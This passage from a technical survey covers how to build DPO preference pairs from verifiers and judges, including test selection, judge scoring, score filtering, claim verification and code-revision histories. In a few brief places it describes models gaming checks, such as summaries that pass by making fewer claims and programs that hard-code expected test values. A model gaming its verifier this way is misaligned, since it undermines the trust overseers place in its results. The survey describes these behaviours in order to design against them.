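2. The chosen test is the hardest one that this program passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
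3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails.
4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests among those that fail the rejected test.

A program that fails an easy test is probably wrong, and one that passes many tests, including a hard one, is more likely to be right. Each output in the pair consists of a program, a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the following assertions, and the selected test. The chosen program satisfies its test and the rejected one doesn't, so the pair is reliably ordered in that respect even if both programs are wrong.

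A stronger model's tests served to check the pairs. The chosen program was correct in 51.9% of DSTC's pairs, against 45.1% for the baseline, and the rejected program was correct in 16.7%, against 23.1%. Together with the share of correctly ordered pairs, these figures determine the full breakdown:

| Pairs | Right over wrong | Wrong over wrong | Right over right | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
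| Baseline | 26.2% | 50.7% | 18.9% | 4.2% |
| DSTC | 36.9% | 46.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |

DSTC more than halves the reversed pairs, but nearly half of its pairs still contain two wrong programs. The gains in coding ability were correspondingly modest. Training with DSTC raised a 15-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, from 72.0% to 74.4%, while DPO without DSTC lowered it to 70.1%. On MBPP, DPO without DSTC scored slightly higher, at 76.9% against 76.4% with DSTC.

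### Scores from another model

A judge model needs neither a final answer nor a program to run, so it can be used on almost any task. But success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) trained models that answer questions about images. The model wrote four candidate outputs per question, and a Gemini model scored them without seeing the correct answer. The highest-scoring candidate became the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output.

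A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, improved on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. Its score rose from 65.4% to 75.0% on the 500 questions it had trained on, and from 65.0% to 73.0% on 300 new ones.

Lin then applied the same recipe to MMMU, which has harder questions from 30 subjects, using all six combinations of three Qwen models and two Gemini judges. Accuracy on the training questions rose by 3.52 points on average. In runs that held out 200 questions for testing, accuracy on those questions fell by 1.42 points. The combination that had succeeded on MathVista gained 3.8 points on the training questions but lost 0.8 on new ones. Five of the six combinations improved on the training questions, but only two improved on new ones.

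The judge's errors explain only part of the poor result on new questions. When Lin ordered the candidates by their true correctness, the average gain was 6.67 points on the training questions but only 0.80 on new ones, about 2.2 points better than with the judge. With 200 test questions, a loss of 1.42 points is roughly three answers, so its exact size is uncertain. A repeat on ScienceQA, another set of questions with images, showed the same pattern, with a gain of 5.1 points on training questions and a loss of 1.2 on new ones.

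A judge also can't choose a correct output when none of the candidates is correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least one of the four candidates was correct for 58% of the MMMU questions, and the chosen output was correct for 41%.

### How reversed pairs change the update

Since every pair starts DPO training with a weight of 0.5, swapping its chosen and rejected outputs at that point changes nothing in the gradient except its sign:

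$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) = -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\left(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right) = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$$

A reversed pair therefore cancels exactly what the correctly ordered pair would have taught.

If all the pairs pushed in the same direction $g$ and a share $\rho$ of them were reversed, the average update would be

$$(1-\rho)\,g - \rho\,g = (1-2\rho)\,g$$

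Of the 230 usable pairs from the 4-billion-parameter model and Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMMU, 12% were reversed, which gives a factor of 0.76. If 50% were reversed, the model would learn nothing from the pairs, and above 50% it would learn the opposite preference. A prompt with two possible answers, a solve rate of 40% and a vote over 33 outputs has an expected factor of about −0.76. Lin warns against using the factor to predict accuracy, since real pairs push the model in many directions. The factor also leaves out pairs of two wrong outputs, which were about 47% of the 230.

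Reversed pairs gain influence as the model learns the correct order. If the model favours the correct order by a margin of $M$, the reversed pair has a gradient weight of $\sigma(M)$, while the same two outputs in the correct order would have $\sigma(-M)$. The ratio is $e^M$, so at a margin of 2 the reversed pair has about 7.4 times the weight.

A pattern in the errors can matter more than their number. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied this for GRPO, where randomly flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the verdicts also scales the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$. They measured the cosine of the angle between each update and the update from correct labels, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Random flips of up to 30% of the labels left the estimated cosine at about 1. When they instead marked the longest correct outputs wrong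 and the shortest wrong outputs correct, it fell to 0.287 with 20% of the labels flipped and to −0.129 with 31%.

Wilson and colleagues found that the mistakes of majority votes behaved like random flips in the five models they measured. Wrong majorities on different prompts had little in common, so the errors cancelled over a batch. This helps explain why training on votes often works so well. The collapse to "1" shows how it can stop working, since a mistake repeated on every prompt adds up instead of cancelling. Correct labels kept an advantage even without a collapse. After 20 training steps, a majority vote of 64 responses per problem was right on 77.2% of 500 test problems for the model trained on votes and 84.5% for the model trained on correct labels, up from 74.7% for both at the start. Wilson and colleagues didn't test DPO on a few pairs per prompt, which may behave differently.

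Lin measured the directions of DPO updates from judged pairs. On MathVista, the update from the judge's pairs had a cosine of 0.76 with the update from correctly ordered pairs, which had a cosine of 0.78 with the update needed for new questions. Because the corresponding angles, about 41° and 39°, add up to less than 90°, the judge's update was certain to help on new questions, at least initially. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MMMU with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the angles were about 68° and 72°, which add up to more than 90°, so there was no such guarantee. The judge's update there pointed slightly away from the update needed for new questions, with a cosine of −0.13.

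### Filtering on the chosen output's score

A developer who wants cleaner pairs might keep those with the largest gap between the two scores. Lin found it better to ignore the gap and keep the pairs whose chosen output has the highest score, a rule called asymmetric acceptance gating. The two rules gave these shares of correct chosen outputs for the 4-billion-parameter model with Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMMU:

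| Share of pairs kept | Highest chosen score | Largest score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 52% |
| 80% | 63% | 51% |
| 60% | 81% | 49% |
| 40% | 87% | 47% |

A large gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs may mean only that the rejected output is terrible. Suppose one pair has scores of 0.70 and 0.05 and another has 0.95 and 0.50. Filtering on the gap favours the first pair, even though the judge gave its chosen output a lower score. The chosen output's score is directly relevant to whether training will reinforce a mistake. That score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, as long as outputs with higher scores are more often correct.

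In the main experiments, the rule kept only pairs whose chosen output scored at least 0.9. For the 4-billion-parameter model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, this reduced the share of reversed pairs from 12.0% to 4.6%. Across the six combinations, scores on new MMMU questions fell by an average of 1.42 points with unfiltered pairs and rose by 0.98 with filtered pairs, and filtering gave the better result in all six. Having fewer pairs doesn't explain the benefit. With equal numbers of pairs, MathVista scores rose 10 points with the rule and 4 with random selection, but fell 2 with filtering on the gap.

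Part of the benefit of filtering comes from which questions remain. Over three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on new MMMU questions averaged 54.0% with the filtered pairs. Training on every pair with its outputs in the correct order gave 51.2%, while using the correct order on only the questions that remained after filtering gave 54.8%. The filtering rule may have selected questions that were more useful to learn from, as well as questions that the judge could mark.

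Even when the chosen output has a high score, the rejected output may also be correct. Lin also tried keeping only pairs with a high chosen score and a low rejected score, matched for the number of pairs, and this reached 52.7%. Removing too many pairs can reduce the gain. On the training questions, keeping 60% of the pairs gave a gain of 10.8 points, while keeping 20% gave 7.1, even though 92% of the chosen outputs were then correct.

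### When saying less is a way to pass

Confidence in the chosen output is little help if the scoring rewards the wrong thing. A judge that counts errors in a summary can give a perfect score to one that makes hardly any claims. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with summaries of hospital stays. Their method, VERI-DPO, splits each summary into claims, and a fine-tuned medical model labels each claim as supported by the patient's records, not supported (contradicted), or not addressed.

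The verifier's labels are unreliable. Even its high-confidence flags for contradicted claims were right only about 29% of the time on the development data, and they caught 18% of such claims. But only about 8% of all claims were contradicted, so a flagged claim was over three times as likely to be contradicted as an average one. Several flags in one summary and none in another can therefore be evidence that the first contains more contradicted claims, even though a single flag is weak evidence.

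VERI-DPO scores a summary with $n_A$ supported, $n_B$ contradicted and $n_C$ unaddressed claims, $n$ in total, as

$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - \text{penalties}$$

where the penalties are for repetition and for text about the summary itself. A summary with ten supported and two contradicted claims scores $10 - 6 + 3 = 7$. One with four supported claims and nothing else scores $4 + 1 = 5$. The short summary would win on error rate, but it loses here because it leaves out so much.

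Rules for the pairs add further protection:

- The chosen summary must lead by at least 2 in this score.
- The two summaries may differ by at most six claims, which rules out pairing the two in the example.
- The chosen summary may contain at most two claims that the verifier labels as contradicted, and at most one high-confidence flag.
- The rejected summary must contain at least one high-confidence flag.

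From 2,160 prompts with eight candidate summaries each, these rules produced 1,513 pairs. The chosen summaries had on average 0.1 more claims than the rejected ones. In a comparison that ranked candidates by $(n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C)/n$ and dropped the limits on length and repetition, the chosen summaries had 1.6 fewer claims. Those pairs differed more in verifier-flagged errors, but training on them produced a worse model. GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, marked 8.6% of that model's claims as contradicted, against 7.4% with the full rules, and the model repeated itself about five times as much. The rules about high-confidence flags mattered less. Without them and the cap on contradicted claims, GPT-4o marked 7.1% of claims as contradicted.

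On 120 test prompts from 20 patients, the main model, trained with the full rules, wrote longer summaries than the original model and included more supported claims, so it did not improve by saying less. The share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the verifier that had built the pairs, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. The verifier's figure probably overstates the improvement, since training had optimised for its verdicts. Two researchers in the field compared summaries without knowing their source. They preferred the main model's summaries for accuracy in 56 of 100 judgements and the original's in 18. They also preferred the main model's summaries for keeping important information, by 47 to 20.

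The benefit shrank on a newer set of records from 1,000 other patients. GPT-4o's figure fell from 11.2% to 10.2%, and the number of claims per summary barely changed.

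## Sampling whole responses and pairing passes with failures

Once a developer has a verifier, the simplest pairs come from complete responses to the same prompt. One round takes six steps:

1. Sample $N$ responses to each prompt from the current policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Run the verifier on every response.
3. Remove duplicates and truncated responses, meaning those that hit the length limit before finishing.
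4. Split the rest into passes and failures, and skip the prompt if either group is empty.
5. Pair passes with failures.
6. Cap the number of pairs per prompt.

Truncated responses usually fail because they contain no final answer, so keeping them as rejected responses would mostly teach the model to finish sooner. The cap on pairs per prompt stops prompts with many passes and many failures from dominating the data.

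*Q-Reflector* applies this procedure on a small scale to its model for judging phone actions from screenshots. For each of 880 training actions with known verdicts, the researchers sampled five responses at a temperature of 0.8 (temperature sets how random the sampling is). A response passed if its verdict matched the known one. They discarded duplicate, truncated and incorrectly formatted responses, then paired up to the first two remaining failures for each action with a pass. This gave 559 pairs, so at least 321 actions contributed none.

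### Which prompts yield a pair

A prompt yields a pair only if its responses include both a pass and a failure. Suppose the verifier makes no errors, the responses are independent and the solve rate is $p$. All $N$ responses are then correct with probability $p^N$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{prompt yields a pair}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

The formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$:

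| Solve rate | 8 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Sampling therefore favours prompts of middling difficulty. If a set has equal numbers of prompts at solve rates of 5%, 50% and 95%, and we draw eight samples and keep at most one pair per prompt, about 60% of the pairs come from the 50% prompts. Using every combination of a pass and a failure strengthens the bias, because the expected number of combinations per prompt is $N(N-1)\,p(1-p)$. With eight samples, that is 14 at a solve rate of 50% and 2.7 at 5% or 95%, so the 50% prompts would supply about 72% of the pairs.

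Losing the easy prompts matters little because the model already solves them, but losing the hard ones removes the problems it has yet to learn to solve.

With a real verifier, the pass rate $q$ from the section on verifier errors replaces $p$. At the 5% rate of false passes used there, a prompt the model can never solve yields a pair of two wrong responses about a third of the time with eight samples, but 79% of the time with 30. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) derives a similar result for choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, where the chance of accepting a bad response to a hard prompt grows with $N$. Drawing extra samples on hard prompts therefore requires a strict verifier.

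They also take many samples. A 90% chance of getting a pair requires 45 samples at a solve rate of 5% and 230 at 1%. Drawing that many for every prompt would be wasteful. *Knapsack RL* (2025), written for online reinforcement learning, instead divides a fixed total number of samples among prompts according to solve rates estimated from earlier samples. Prompts that the model has never solved share the remaining samples. *BEACON* (2025) replaces a fixed 16 samples per prompt with a rule for when to stop sampling, and the average number of samples it needed tended to fall in later rounds of DPO.

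A higher temperature mainly helps with easy prompts. If it lowers a prompt's solve rate from 99% to 90%, the chance that 30 samples include both a pass and a failure rises from 26% to 96%. The new failures may be less useful, though, because the model seldom makes those mistakes at its normal temperature. On a hard prompt, more randomness might produce an approach that the model rarely tries, or it might just add more mistakes.

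For prompts with no passes, a developer can insert a correct reference solution. This removes the $(1-p)^N$ term, so every prompt with at least one failure yields a pair. But the inserted text is off-policy, and training on it can make the model worse. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoME*, trained an agent that operates a phone and sampled ten responses for each action. When all ten were wrong, they tried pairing the reference reasoning with one of the failures. Adding these pairs to the others lowered accuracy from 66.98% to 65.96% on AITZ and from 72.61% to 70.04% on AMEX, two sets of phone tasks. They attribute this to the gap between the reference text and the model's own outputs, although the difficulty of these prompts may also have contributed.

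Another option keeps the text closer to the model's own. In *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reveal the correct answer to the model when none of its responses passes, and sample again. But a model that knows the answer can work backwards to it, so a pass is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

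The 2024 recipe of Pang and colleagues is still a good worked example because they tested several of its parts separately. They started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which newer models have long since surpassed, and about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. In each round, they sampled 30 responses per problem and compared the final answers with the known ones. They added the human-written solution to the passes so that every problem had a chosen output.

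They then made ten pairs per problem by going through the passes and the failures in parallel, returning to the start of a list when it ran out. For Natalia's clips, with A and D as the passes and B and C as the failures, this would give A over B, D over C, then A over B again, so A would never be paired with C. After removing overlong examples and problems without failures, they had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

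Their loss adds a term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen output in tokens, and $\alpha$ is set to 1. The new term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen output, averaged over its tokens. It penalises any fall in the chosen output's probability, which plain DPO allows.

| Training | GSM8K test accuracy |
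|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Round 1, DPO without the likelihood term | 61.8% |
| Round 1, fine-tuning on the chosen outputs only | 65.2% |
| Round 1, full loss | 73.1% |
| Round 1, full loss, twice as many pairs | 74.8% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

The two parts of the loss work much better together than either does alone. The probabilities that Pang and colleagues tracked during training suggest why. Under plain DPO, the chosen outputs became less probable. Fine-tuning on the chosen outputs made them more probable, but raised the probability of the rejected outputs almost as much. Only the combined loss moved the two probabilities in opposite directions. Fine-tuning first and then running plain DPO did not match the combined loss, reaching only 60.3%.

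The benefit varied by task. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy started at 12.5% and after one round was 17.7% with the term and 12.4% without it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 84.8% with the term and 82.8% without it. *Rethinking DPO* reports shortcomings in the combined loss, and later experiments did not always find that the added term helped.

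Training on twice as many pairs in one round, by raising the number per problem, gained 1.7 points, while a second round gained 4.9. More pairs of the same kind therefore can't explain most of the second round's gain. The comparison doesn't isolate a single cause, because the second round brought both new responses from a better model and a new reference policy.

By the third round, the model solved so many problems that failures were becoming scarce. Pang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 to get more failures, but gains still shrank to 0.5 points in round four. The shortage was worse on ARC-Challenge, where the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000. With up to 20 pairs per question, the last 5,000 could have come from as few as 250 of the 7,700 training questions. On MATH, where the model still failed most problems, each round produced about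 75,000 pairs.

### Which pass to pair with which failure

A pass-fail verifier gives every pass the same score, so its scores can't rank one pass above another. A developer can pair passes with failures at random or use every combination. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used every combination. With eight passes and eight failures, that makes 64 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. If a prompt's only passing response is actually wrong, that response is the chosen output in every pair from that prompt.

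V-STaR instead used the pairs to train a verifier. Hosseini and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem in each of three rounds. They fine-tuned one model on the passes and used DPO to train a second, the verifier, on the pairs. Given many candidate solutions to a new problem, the verifier picked the one to which it assigned the highest probability. Accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher than with earlier methods in maths and 4 to 12 points higher in programming.

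The DPO-trained model's accuracy at writing its own solutions began to fall after a small number of updates, even as it got much better at picking correct ones. Likelihood displacement is one possible cause. The experiment doesn't show whether using every combination of passing and failing solutions contributed to the decline.

More combinations may also add little. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) had GPT-4o score responses to open-ended instructions from 0 to 6. The researchers paired every response that scored at least 5 with every response that scored at least two points lower. They used a looser rule when the model's own response beat GPT-4o's. Final scores were within 2.1 points of each other, with no trend, whether the researchers sampled one, three, five or seven responses per prompt. They trained each version only once, so small differences could be noise.

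When the verifier gives finer scores, such as the share of tests passed or a judge's rating, a common rule pairs the best response with the worst. This works less well with many samples. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200, scored them with a reward model and trained four models on best-against-worst pairs. Performance on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 open-ended instructions, fluctuated or fell as the number of samples grew.

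To find out why, they selected seven responses per prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained each model separately on each of the 21 possible pairings. The most reliable pairing used a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected response two standard deviations below it. With this pairing, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model won 48.18% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, about three points more than with best against worst. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the model won only 34.63%.

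The worst of 200 responses is probably a poor choice for the rejected response because it is so unusual. A model can learn to avoid it without learning much about the mistakes it usually makes. The training loss fits this explanation, since it was lowest for best-against-worst pairs even though they didn't produce the best model.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, so the rule selects less extreme failures than the best pairing in their experiment did. Performance still improved with more samples, up to a point.

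Large score gaps also worked better in experiments with image generators. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) compared using all six pairs from four images with using only the widest-gap pair or only the narrowest-gap pair. Wide gaps helped, while narrow ones made the model worse. A narrow gap may be no larger than the scorer's error, in which case the order of the pair is close to random. A pair can have a wide gap even when its chosen response is bad, which is why Lin's filter on the chosen score worked better than a filter on the gap.

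Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but they measure the margin in implicit reward, which depends on the model being trained and not on a verifier. They sampled eight responses per prompt and found that pairs with the smallest margin trained a better model than random pairs, while pairs with the largest margin trained a worse one. They calculated the margin before labelling the pairs, to decide which ones to label.

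The two findings are compatible because a large gap in verifier scores means the pair is probably in the right order, while a small gap in implicit reward means the model hasn't yet learned that order. In Yang and colleagues' data, the model's ordering agreed with the label for 55% of the smallest-margin pairs and 63% of the largest-margin ones. A pass and a failure with similar implicit rewards would meet both criteria, though neither experiment tested this combination.

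Yang and colleagues' rule requires a reference policy older than the model that generates the responses, and they kept the same early model as the reference throughout. In Pang and colleagues' recipe, the generating model is itself the reference policy at the start of each round, so every implicit reward is zero and the rule can't distinguish between pairs.

A developer who wants varied outputs can choose pairs for diversity. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) pairs the most unusual response above a score threshold with the most typical response below it. With a pass-fail verifier, the developer could pair the most unusual pass with the most typical failure, but the verifier may have passed that unusual response by mistake.

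### Ranking correct responses by their reasoning

None of these rules rank passes against each other unless the verifier gives finer scores than pass or fail, so a muddled pass is as likely to become a chosen output as a clear one. A prompt whose samples all pass yields no pairs. At a solve rate of 95%, eight samples are all correct 66% of the time. A developer needs a second signal to train the model on differences between correct responses.

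For their phone agent, Liu and colleagues measured how much each stage of the reasoning helped to predict the correct action. The agent describes the screen, plans the next subtask and decides what to do before it issues a command. The information gain of stage $e$ is

$$IG_e = \log\frac{p(a^* \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_e)}{p(a^* \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{e-1})}$$

where $a^*$ is the correct action and $t_1,\dots,t_e$ are the stages written so far. Separately trained models estimate these probabilities. If the plan raises the probability of the correct action from 0.2 to 0.6, its gain is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. If a confused decision then lowers it to 0.3, the gain of that stage is about −0.69.

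When all ten responses were correct, Liu and colleagues considered only those in which every stage had a positive gain, and chose the one with the highest product of total gain and action accuracy. They rejected the response with the lowest total gain among those with at least one unhelpful stage. When only some responses were correct, they chose the best correct one in a similar way and rejected the incorrect one with the lowest total gain.

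This method reached 66.98% on AITZ and 72.61% on AMEX, compared with 65.37% and 70.20% for DPO with a reward based only on the action. Part of the improvement came from pairs of two correct responses, without which accuracy was 65.93% and 72.15%. However, information gain measures whether the text helps predict the right action, not whether it is true, so a response that guessed the action early and then made up a justification could score well.

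Ranking correct responses with a learned verifier doesn't always help. In one variant of V-STaR, Hosseini and colleagues sampled 64 programs per task and kept up to eight correct ones, choosing those their verifier ranked highest. After three rounds on MBPP, they found no substantial gain over the simpler method.

Cho and colleagues go further by rewriting the correct responses. They assume that correct solutions to a problem share a few necessary steps, which they call decision pivots. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on the task, merges several correct responses into a short one that keeps these steps. The short response becomes the chosen output, and each original correct response becomes a rejected one.

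They also tried selecting pairs with two scores. One score came from ROSCOE, a set of general measures of reasoning text such as coherence and grammar, and the other measured how many of the shared steps a response contained. These are the results for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on logic questions, medical exam questions and competition maths:

| Pairs used for DPO | LogiQA | MedQA | MATH500 |
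|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 15.9% | 63.6% |
| Selected by ROSCOE | 46.9% | 23.3% | 67.7% |
| Selected by shared steps | 46.6% | 23.6% | 68.0% |
| Rewritten response over the originals | 50.4% | 28.6% | 69.2% |

Selecting by shared steps did no better than selecting by general measures of the text, so the advantage of the full method seems to come from the rewriting. The advantage also depended on having several responses to merge. Accuracy on LogiQA was 43.7% with one response per problem, 49.9% with three and 51.1% with ten.

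These gains may have causes other than better reasoning. The starting score on MedQA is below what guessing among four or five options would give, so the model may partly have learned to answer in the expected format. The fine-tuned copy may also have passed on knowledge of the task, since the MedQA score fell to 25.0% when the original model did the rewriting. The pairs also taught brevity, because the preferred responses were condensed versions of the rejected ones. The trained model's responses averaged 750 tokens, compared with 1,184 for a model trained on its unedited reasoning.

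## Pairing a failed attempt with its own correction

When none of a prompt's samples passes, a developer can show the model one of its failures, along with the verifier's report, and ask for a revision. If the revision passes, it becomes the chosen output and the original failure becomes the rejected one. This yields usable pairs for some hard prompts without a reference solution. The difference within a pair is also more specific to the error, because a debugged program may differ from the faulty one only where the bug was, while two independently sampled programs can differ in every line.

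### From revision history to pair

The loop has four steps:

1. Generate an attempt from the prompt.
2. Run the verifier, and stop if the attempt passes.
3. Otherwise, add the attempt and the verifier's message to the prompt.
4. Generate a revision and return to step 2, up to a fixed number of revisions.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IterPref*, illustrate the idea with a function that computes sample variance. In a simpler version, the function must return 0 for a list with one number, and the tests expect 4 for [2, 4, 6] and 0 for [5]. The first attempt divides by the wrong number:

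```python
def sample_variance(xs):
    mean = sum(xs) / len(xs)
    total = sum((x - mean) ** 2 for x in xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

For [2, 4, 6] it divides 8 by 3 and returns about 2.67. After seeing the test report, the model changes the last line to divide by `len(xs) - 1`. The first test now passes, but [5] causes a division by zero. A second revision passes both tests:

```python
def sample_variance(xs):
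    if len(xs) == 1:
        return 0
    mean = sum(xs) / len(xs)
    total = sum((x - mean) ** 2 for x in xs)
    return total / (len(xs) - 1)
```

The history contains two failed versions followed by one that passes, so the final version can be the chosen output and either earlier version the rejected one. Wu and colleagues pick the rejected version at random.

### How IterPref builds its pairs

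For IterPref, GPT-4o wrote the tasks, the programs and the tests. About 36.7% of the programs passed on the first attempt, and 67.5% had passed after five revisions. Most of the rise came in the first three revisions, and the fifth fixed only 1.2% of programs. Wu and colleagues discarded the programs that passed on the first attempt, because they had no failed version to pair, and those that never passed. By these figures, about 31% of the tasks produced a pair.

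They started with 104,000 samples and removed a pair if any of these conditions held:

- The changed lines in the rejected program were only comments.
- The rejected program had more than 20 changed lines.
- Either program was longer than 2,048 tokens.
- Both programs had the same abstract syntax tree, a representation of a program's structure that ignores comments and spacing.

This left 84,000 pairs. GPT-4o then checked whether the two programs in each pair differed in logic. Removing the pairs that differed only in things like formatting or variable names left 59,302.

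Wu and colleagues find the changed code by computing the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that both programs contain in the same order. Every line outside it counts as changed. In the rejected program, the first attempt above, the only changed line is `return total / len(xs)`. In the chosen program, the final version, the changed lines are the two that handle a single number and the new last line.

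The loss treats the two programs differently. The chosen program's log-ratio $h(y_w)$ covers all its tokens, as in ordinary DPO, but the rejected program's covers only the tokens in its changed lines, $D^-$:

$$h'(y_l) = \sum_{i\,:\,y_{l,i}\in D^-}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x,\,y_{l,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x,\,y_{l,<i})}$$

Here $y_{l,i}$ is the rejected program's token at position $i$, and $y_{l,<i}$ is the tokens before it. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta[h(y_w)-h'(y_l)])$, which no longer penalises correct lines for appearing in a faulty program.

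The mask also leads training to make an opening that both programs share more probable. In ordinary DPO, the shared opening has the same log-ratio in each program, so it cancels. With the mask, it counts only in the chosen program. The masked loss therefore works partly like fine-tuning on the chosen program, with a penalty for the faulty lines.

A fix that only adds lines leaves nothing in the rejected program to penalise. For example, the second revision above only added a check, so all four lines of the first revision appear in order in the final version. If the first revision is the rejected program, $D^-$ is empty and the loss only raises the probability of the chosen program. A developer can instead use an earlier failure from the history as the rejected program.

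### Results against ordinary DPO

Wu and colleagues trained four models on these pairs and averaged nine scores from four families of coding benchmarks. The likelihood term in this table is the one that Pang and colleagues added to DPO:

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with likelihood term | Masked DPO | Masked DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B Instruct | 45.5% | 45.5% | 43.6% | 48.8% | 49.9% |
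| CodeQwen1.5 7B Chat | 49.3% | 47.0% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| StarCoder2 15B | – | – | 30.9% | – | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.9% | – | 42.7% | – | 56.3% |

Without the mask, training on corrections did not raise the average score of any of the three models with a full starting score. Wu and colleagues also reproduced an earlier method that independently samples 100 programs per problem and pairs passing programs with failing ones, which averaged 44.8%, 47.6%, 34.9% and 48.9% for the four models. Correction pairs beat these averages for all four models with the mask, but for only one without it.

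Most of the gain came from fine-tuning on the chosen programs. On HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions, Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 63.6% before training, 80.4% after fine-tuning on the chosen programs alone, and 81.9% with the masked loss and likelihood term. With the same pairs but no mask, it averaged about 63.1%, no better than before training, because the loss penalised the whole rejected program. For CodeQwen, fine-tuning accounted for 3.1 of the 4.5 points gained.

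The results also depended on which lines were masked. Adding one or two lines of context around each change lowered CodeQwen's average from 82.2% to 76.4%. When Wu and colleagues masked the unchanged lines of the chosen program, the model lost its basic ability to write code.

Since the programs came from GPT-4o, some of these gains probably reflect the knowledge of a stronger model. The experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain from correcting its own programs.

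Each revision also gives a wrong program another chance to pass the tests. Suppose the model can't solve a task, each wrong program has an independent 5% chance of passing, and the loop allows five revisions. About 21% of such tasks would then produce a pair in which both programs are wrong. The real rate could be higher, because test reports often show the expected values and a model can hard-code them. It is safer to use some tests for feedback and hold out others to judge the final version.

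### The revision had more to go on

A first attempt depends only on the task $x$, but the model samples a revision from $\pi(\cdot\mid x, y_0, c)$, where $y_0$ is the failed attempt and $c$ is the feedback. If a developer drops $y_0$ and $c$ and pairs both outputs under $x$, the revision may be text that the model would almost never write given $x$ alone.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that this gap compounds over the tokens of an output. If removing the history makes each token 2% less probable, a 300-token revision becomes only about 0.2% as probable. The DPO loss doesn't show this, because log-ratios start at zero however improbable the output is. Some revisions, such as one that opens by apologising for the previous answer, don't make sense without the history.

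There are three main ways to build the pairs, and they train different abilities:

| Prompt | Chosen output | Rejected output | What the pair trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Passing revision | Failed earlier attempt | Solving the task at once |
| Task, failed attempt and feedback | Passing revision | Failing revision of the same attempt | Correcting a failure |
| Task only | Whole history that ends in success | Whole history that ends in failure | Attempting, checking and correcting in one output |

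### Teaching the model to solve the task at once

IterPref places both the failed attempt and its correction under the original prompt. *Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (2024) does the same for questions about images, with a DPO loss conditioned only on the question and the image.

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, use this format for reasoning. For each of 450 problems, they sampled eight solutions, each using a different strategy such as working backwards, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored them from 0 to 1. They returned solutions scoring below 0.4 to the model that wrote them, with instructions to fix local mistakes but keep the strategy. The model revised each solution until it scored at least 0.6 or had gone through five rounds. In most of the 2,680 resulting pairs, the preferred response is a revised solution and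 the rejected one is its original. Both use the same strategy, so training on these pairs teaches a model to execute a strategy better rather than to switch to another.

Mohsin and colleagues kept a revision only if it raised the score. That removes failed repairs, but it also favours revisions that the judge overrates, which can happen in each of the five rounds. The rising scores are therefore not independent evidence that the solutions improved.

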